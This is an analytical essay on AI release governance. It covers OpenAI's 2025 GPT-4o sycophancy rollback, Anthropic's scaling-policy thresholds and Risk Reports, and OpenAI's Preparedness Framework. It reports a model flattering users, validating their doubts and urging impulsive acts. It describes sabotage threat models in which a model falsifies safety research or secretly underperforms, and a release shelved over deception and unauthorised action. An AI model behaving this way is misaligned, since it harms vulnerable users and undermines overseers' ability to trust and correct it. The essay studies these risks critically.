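In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers thought that a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results looked good and the users who had tried it liked it. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour AI researchers call *sycophancy*, so OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

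OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, released on 29 April, attributes the problem mainly to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), released on 2 May, gives much more detail and adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

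### What changed in training

OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves.

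The April update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

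### The evidence before release

OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it showed | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts | Generally good results | Sycophancy, because none of the release tests tracked it |
| Safety evaluations | No reason to block the launch | Harm without a malicious user, which these tests mostly didn't cover |
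| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | Users seemed to like it | Whether they liked it because it flattered them |
| Hands-on testing by staff, known as "vibe checks" | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | How serious the problem was |

OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse, because its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work wasn't part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

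The two sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem in Slack but nobody wrote it into the test results, so that the people deciding on release would have seen a vaguer warning than the one in Slack.

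### Why the numbers outweighed the testers

OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". In that framing, the testers had the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did before the *Challenger* launch, and OpenAI had no test they could use to quantify their concern.

The decision had some justification. Testers often disagree about tone, and a company that stopped for every vague misgiving would release very little. The numbers also seemed to come from several sources that agreed.

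However, they were less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also used such ratings to judge A/B tests. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn more of it, whether by giving better answers or by flattering people. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test were also more likely to return to the new version daily, but flattery could produce that result too.

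Later research supports this doubt about A/B tests. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study of 11 AI models, published in *Science* in March 2026. When given personal dilemmas, the models sided with the user 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers, which left them more convinced that they were right. If the testers were right, OpenAI should therefore have expected the A/B result it got, so that result wasn't evidence against them.

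An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI says only that a small number of users took part in the A/B test. If the test had 10,000 users, about seven would be in this group, and even terrible responses to all seven would barely change the average.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. I would put it more narrowly, because measurements should usually outweigh impressions when both address the same question. In this case, nobody had measured what was bothering the testers.

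### Four missing entries

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a risk register, an uncertainty register or a rule for warnings like this one. The entries below are invented, but they use only what OpenAI could have known before the launch.

| Document | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | There is no attacker. A distressed user shares a harmful belief, the model agrees with it over many messages, and the user acts on it. |
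| Risk register | The update may make the model more sycophantic. Likelihood unknown, because no release test measures it. Owner: the head of Model Behavior. |
| Uncertainty register | Do users prefer the new version because it is more useful or because it flatters them? Until someone finds out, the A/B result doesn't count in favour of release. |
| Do-not-cross policy | If expert testers report a change in behaviour that no existing test measures, OpenAI doesn't release the update until people outside the product team have tested for it. |

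The threat model may be the most important of these. Wren's threat model starts with a criminal group, and OpenAI's blocking tests also concentrated on malicious users. A team that starts every scenario with an attacker will probably overlook harm the model does to ordinary users who trust it.

Under the do-not-cross rule, a single uneasy tester can delay a release long enough for a test, but can't block it forever. In this case a simple test might have been enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the launch, a user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Reviewers could have given the old and new versions a few hundred bad ideas and compared the answers within days.

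### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination (making things up), deception and personality, as grounds to block a launch. It would block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try updates early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

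OpenAI published sycophancy results within about three months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. Early A/B tests this time measured sycophancy directly, and it was 69% less common with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that this kind of training may teach a model to flatter people without them noticing. If OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and testing, the test would be poor at catching this subtler flattery.

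The offline test also used fixed messages, whereas sycophancy often develops over a conversation. *FIGS* (2026), a study of eight newer models, found that 94% of the failures came after the first reply. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, failed 27.4% of the study's sycophancy scenarios. When instructed to put accuracy first, it failed 3.1%, but its failure rate in scenarios where some validation was appropriate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A company that sets a limit on flattery therefore also needs a test for coldness.

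OpenAI added tests for emotional harm later. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when OpenAI ran new tests retrospectively on the August 2025 version of GPT-5, 50.7% of responses were acceptable for emotional reliance and 27.3% for mental health. The October version scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores don't measure how GPT-5 performed in ordinary use. But they show that GPT-5 launched, three months after the sycophancy case, with a serious weakness that no release test covered. By April 2026, OpenAI was testing for these harms in long simulated conversations (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

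It is harder to check whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches. The best evidence that it has is its cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release in September 2026 (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). The stated reasons were deception and acting without permission, both behaviour problems.

A month earlier, though, OpenAI had released an update despite a bad result. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke its safety policies rose from 3.3% in the previous model to 9.9% in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update, calls the increase statistically significant. OpenAI went ahead because it saw no increase in bad responses in experiments with real users, and said it would investigate why the results differed. This is a better argument than the one it made in April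 2025, because this time OpenAI was looking for the harm itself. But such conversations are rare, and the card doesn't give the size of the experiments, so readers can't judge how large an increase the experiments could have missed. The card also has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may have tested for it without publishing the results.

OpenAI did better at disclosing limitations. On 29 October 2026 it updated the model for free users to make answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the same day that the new version made more factual errors than the one it replaced on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI launched it even though hallucination was on the list of grounds to block a launch. It could reply that the error rates were still lower than those of its August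 model. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke its promise or decided that the problem was too small to matter.

The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

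### Fast withdrawal as a safeguard

One defense of OpenAI is that its last safeguard, monitoring after launch, worked. OpenAI argues that tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. It noticed the trouble within three days and began the rollback on the fourth, both possible only because it hosted the model.

OpenAI barely staged the rollout. After the small A/B test, it released the update to everyone in two days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Stopping at 1% for a week would have limited exposure to about five million people. That would have helped only if OpenAI had monitored for sycophancy, since the A/B testers had liked the update.

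Withdrawing an update also requires a safe earlier version to restore. OpenAI went back to the version from late March, but Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included the March version, and OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. People noticed the April version's absurd flattery at once, but the mildly sycophantic March version stayed in use for months.

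Withdrawing a model gets harder once people are attached to it. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, but users objected so strongly that it kept the model for paying customers until February 2026. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων* reports that only 0.1% of customers, about 800,000 people, used it by then.

A rollback can't undo what people have already done on a model's advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, but cautions that such reports don't prove the chatbot caused the harm. The April update was live for only a few days, so most of these cases probably have more to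 do with earlier and later versions.

A risk register can reasonably list fast withdrawal as a safeguard against irritating answers or bad business advice that nobody has acted on yet. Fast withdrawal should count as little or no protection against a death, or against a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Even if OpenAI switched that model off the same day, the person would still have the instructions.

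## Anthropic's thresholds and risk reports, 2025 to 2026

When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with stronger safeguards than it had put on any earlier one. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind that decision, and a similar doubt might not lead to stronger safeguards today.

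### A threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added defences that were harder to bypass and made the model weights harder to steal.

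CBRN-3, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, was the capability threshold that required ASL-3. A model would reach it if it could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, produce or deploy such weapons.

When it launched Opus 4, Anthropic said it had to move to the higher level of safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if it hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below one. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone who wanted the weaker safeguards, whereas on the eve of the *Challenger* launch it had been on the engineers who wanted to wait.

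Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) gives two main reasons why the company couldn't say the same of Opus 4. Opus 4 did clearly better on test tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

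Anthropic also ran a human uplift trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports that the plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those written without it.

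Chance can strongly affect results from groups this small. If each group had nine people and scores within a group typically differed from the average by 60%, the 95% range for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 4.4. Writing a better plan also doesn't show that a person could carry it out. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether tests like these measure the real danger from amateurs.

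Anthropic later conceded much of this. Its post explaining the new policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

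The doubt about Opus 4 led Anthropic to change the safeguards but didn't affect its decision to release the model. Taking this precaution was fairly easy because Anthropic had started preparing the ASL-3 measures after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before it knew whether it would need them. It later said they had come at a reasonable cost. Had the safeguards not been ready, the same rule would have required Anthropic to delay the release, which would have been a much harder test of the rule.

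### What the safeguards had to stop

Anthropic withheld the details of its threat model to avoid giving anyone ideas. In general terms, its experts said that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and usually has at least one bottleneck. They thought an AI model would help most through repeated conversations over a long period. Anthropic therefore aimed its safeguards at extended assistance rather than single facts that anyone can look up.

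Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past all of a model's protections. Its main defence is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' messages and Claude's output and block a narrow range of harmful material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. It also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, searches public forums and black markets for them, and aims to repair the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. Vetted customers can get exemptions for legitimate research.

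Anthropic protects the weights by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The file is so large that a thief would need a long time to copy it at that speed, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

The ASL-3 report also has a footnote that resembles an entry in an uncertainty register. In it, Anthropic says it doesn't know how long an attacker would need access to the model, how many potential attackers there are, or whether the path to a weapon will become simpler or more complex. It plans to keep consulting experts and to monitor traffic. But the footnote has no deadline and doesn't cover what Anthropic would do if the answers turned out badly.

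Anthropic changed its rules twice shortly before this decision. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals the weights. It argued that the danger came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is poor, because the company loosened the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

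*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the other change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic didn't hide the change, since it had recorded in March 2025 that it was dropping a commitment of this kind. But it declared that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4, and outsiders had no published definition to check that against.

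### The end of the general promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The old promise had applied regardless of what other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone.

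Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had shifted from safety rules towards competitiveness. And the highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, for which Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found RAND's strictest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

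A collective action problem underlies these reasons. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and can do less safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

The promises that remain depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, contains three of them.

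| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
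| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help people make weapons wouldn't trigger either promise to delay unless it had also crossed that threshold. The conditions are also hard to meet, since a company rarely has clear evidence of what its rivals are about to build.

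The burden of proof has also partly shifted. In 2025 Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards unless it could show that a model was well below a threshold. Its two promises to delay now apply only if it concludes that a model is above a threshold, so it has no obligation to delay when it can't tell.

The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, asked Anthropic in its Summer 2026 index to reverse the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the think tank GovAI, is more sympathetic and concludes that it is, on balance, better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI thinks that whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and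 how other companies react.

GovAI is right that a promise nobody intends to keep is worse than none, because people plan around it. But the collective action argument doesn't support everything Anthropic uses it to justify. It is strongest as a reason not to stop all development, since a company that stopped could lose its place in the field. A company that holds back one finished model can continue its research while it waits, so the argument is much weaker there. Anthropic could have kept a firm rule for public releases and made only its promise about development depend on its rivals.

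In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. An option to pause does not replace a do-not-cross policy, which exists to remove the choice of whether to pause.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Version 3 introduced two kinds of document. One, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, sets goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. The goals include keeping central records of all critical AI development and becoming better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress. It can change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one just because it can't reach it. According to the log on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), in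 April the company replaced its completed goal of launching some ambitious security projects with more detailed goals for those projects.

Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering its models together. For each model in scope, it must set out the threat models, the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and describe any ways its practice differed from what it said in the previous report.

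Risk Reports don't follow the launch schedule, so the people approving a release usually aren't working from one. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

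Staff draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. Then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether it is good enough and what to do about development and release. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help choose its directors.

Anthropic needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only if the case depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the risk its models add to what other companies' models already cause. This exception is sensible, because arguments from marginal risk are easy to abuse. If five companies each have a model that gives a criminal the same help, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing. All five then keep selling their models, and none takes responsibility for the total risk. Anthropic has also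 promised to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

The policy requires outside review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. Since April 2026 the Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a version with almost nothing removed. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the deletions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days. Anthropic doesn't yet require them to finish before the board and the Trust see the report, so a harsh review may arrive after the decision. In a separate yearly check, outsiders assess only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

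### The first Risk Report and an outside reviewer

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published with the new policy in February, rated four kinds of catastrophic risk. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Threat | Main safeguards in the summary | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Monitoring, security controls and audits of the model's goals | Very low but not negligible |
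| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Monitoring of research ability and of the model's goals | Very low |
| Someone makes a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Classifiers, repair of jailbreaks, vetting of exempt users and protection of the weights | Very low but not negligible |
| Someone makes a new type of chemical or biological weapon | Monitoring of the model's abilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

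This table is recognisably a risk register. Its ratings are words and, like the scores in a risk matrix, they rank the risks without measuring how far apart they are. The last row has the highest rating, the most doubt and the shortest list of safeguards. However, Opus 4.6 already had the protections in the third row, which would probably hinder some work on new weapons too.

The sabotage section is closer to a safety case. Anthropic imagines a model that writes much of a company's code and uses its position to falsify safety research or plant weaknesses in software. Anthropic argues that there was little reason to expect dangerous goals in the model it assessed, that its audits found none, that the model couldn't have defeated those audits, and that the model's hidden reasoning and ability to work alone were limited. The section then examines eight ways sabotage could happen, including a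 model secretly underperforming on safety work and one distorting decisions inside a major government.

It also gives a rough scale for the harm. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. Because of that increase, Anthropic treats sabotage as nearly as serious as the catastrophes themselves.

METR, which compared the twelve companies' frameworks, had already published a review of a pilot version of this argument, about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in October 2025 (METR, 2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help.

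METR was much more critical of the section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging this kind of question. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

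Even after METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) to anticipate Anthropic's corrections, it thought the section didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Some of that evidence appeared only after the release, so Anthropic can't take credit for it.

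METR's review was roughly the effective challenge that bank supervisors ask for. METR had access to non-public material, found a counting error and published its disagreement. But a bank's validators can keep a faulty model out of use. METR published its findings on 8 May, ten weeks after the report, when customers were already using Opus 4.6, so its review could improve the next report but came too late to affect that release.

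### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic issued four revisions in the four and a half months after version 3.0.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated research, and the statement that Anthropic may pause at any time |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New wording for the threshold on new types of weapons |
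| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrower threshold for automated research, and unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes a list of them. That is better than making changes without disclosing them, but unlike a reactor operator, which needs its regulator's permission to change a limit, Anthropic doesn't need permission from anyone outside the company.

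Anthropic replaced the chemical and biological part of CBRN-3 with CB-1, which covers known types of weapons. A separate threshold, CB-2, covers new types. In February Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet give well-resourced groups extra help with new types of weapons. In May it reworded CB-2 so that a model crosses it only if it can stand in for scarce experts, allowing a well-funded team to do the whole job without recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

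In June Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. It wrote in the system card that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both can be true, because a model can help a team of experts significantly by speeding up its work, even if the team still needs its own specialist.

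Still, significant help for such attackers is itself a warning, and the new wording was only two weeks old. The revision may well be an improvement, since "help" is vague and Anthropic said it wanted to track the real danger better. JPMorgan also had respectable reasons for changing its risk model. As with a bank, the remedy is to judge the AI model under both the old and new wordings and publish both results.

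Crossing CB-2 would also have fewer consequences than the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying paths to a weapon. The stricter standard, with security roughly one level below what RAND called impossible, is among the recommendations for the industry.

The threshold for automated research has been even harder to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

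Since July, the threshold has applied only if overall progress also speeds up. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it. Overall progress is unchanged, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic argues that a steady trend is likely to stay steady, because the two effects may continue to cancel out. But if the shortage ended, progress could double with little warning, and Anthropic would cross its threshold only then.

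### A missing safeguard and a higher rating

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. In it, the company admitted that it had run contractors' conversations with Claude for eleven months without its biological weapons classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for known types of weapons didn't rise above "low".

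The February rating depended partly on a safeguard that wasn't running everywhere. Contractors may be less dangerous than anonymous customers, and a gap in the filters doesn't mean that anyone misused the model. The requirement to report differences between practice and earlier descriptions is useful in cases like this. A simpler check would be to send a harmless test request through every route into the model each week and confirm that the classifiers block it.

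Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about autonomous systems. The rating for automated research rested on weaker evidence than before because, as rud.is points out, Anthropic's models had become too capable for its best tests.

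In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the Trust hadn't used its power to request an outside review and should at minimum do so next time. Anthropic's report describes the company as of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5 (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*). A month is a long time at the current pace, although Anthropic says the delay lets it be more thorough.

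According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model, called "Model 2", that seemed more powerful than Mythos and that it didn't plan to release. thezvi suggests several possible explanations, including that the model is too specialised to sell, so the decision may not reflect restraint. A decision not to release a model is evidence of a working stop rule only if the company says which rule it applied.

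In September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and rated the risk from misalignment "low", compared with "very low" for Opus 5. The policy doesn't set a rating at which Anthropic must stop, so the higher rating didn't by itself require any action.

### Doubts with and without a consequence

Anthropic doesn't publish a separate uncertainty register, but several of its admissions could go into one.

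| The unknown | Anthropic's plan | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3 (May 2025) | Keep testing, and perhaps return to ASL-2 | ASL-3 safeguards from the first day |
| How many attackers there are and how long they would need the model (May 2025) | Consult experts and monitor traffic | None specified |
| Whether Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research (February 2026) | Judge that it hadn't, but write a sabotage report anyway | An extra report, which METR reviewed |
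| Whether a model could help make new types of weapons (February 2026) | Monitor its abilities, and perhaps extend the classifiers | None specified |
| How to measure research ability once models outgrow the tests (February 2026) | Develop new methods | None specified |

The third entry is a partial success. Anthropic wrote that ruling out the threshold was becoming difficult and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, it had promised to write a sabotage report for any clearly stronger one. The doubt led to more evidence and an outside check but didn't affect the release.

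None of the five doubts has a published deadline of the kind in Wren's register, and the UK's nuclear regulators would want a fuller strategy for most of them. The important difference, shown in the last column, is that for Opus 4 the policy already specified what would happen if the doubt stayed open, so nobody had to prove the danger was real. The Opus 4 doubt is also the only one of the five that changed a model's safeguards at launch.

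## GPT-6 Astra and the release OpenAI shelved

In August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, a doubt much like Anthropic's about Opus 4. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. Later that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of behaviour that those danger levels don't measure.

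### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds.

| | High | Critical |
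|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The model significantly increases an existing danger | The model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent |
| In cybersecurity | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal |
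| During development | Security controls, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same |

The framework therefore doesn't forbid releasing a Critical model. It requires a halt, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing a standard and meeting it. Nobody outside OpenAI has to approve that standard, whereas a reactor operator that exceeds a safety limit needs the regulator's permission to restart.

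The framework also doesn't define "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, argues that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI does list examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but warns against using the list as a checklist. OpenAI's standard has no number, so it is much harder to fail than the limit of 0.5 severe incidents a year that Wren's developer set for itself.

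### Two reports and one decision-maker

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compare the scores with levels they chose in advance. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. The results go into a *Capabilities Report*.

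The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reads this report. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study by human experts or outside testers.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a *Safeguards Report*. It lists the ways the release could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the residual risk, and notable limitations of the evidence. This covers much of a threat model and a risk register. The limitations are a start on an uncertainty register, but staff don't have to set a plan or deadline for addressing them. OpenAI promises to publish information about major releases, though it may summarise or redact it.

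The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the residual risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and can decide without them because the group has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Unlike a bank's validators, who can stop the use of a faulty model, the group can challenge a launch but can't stop it.

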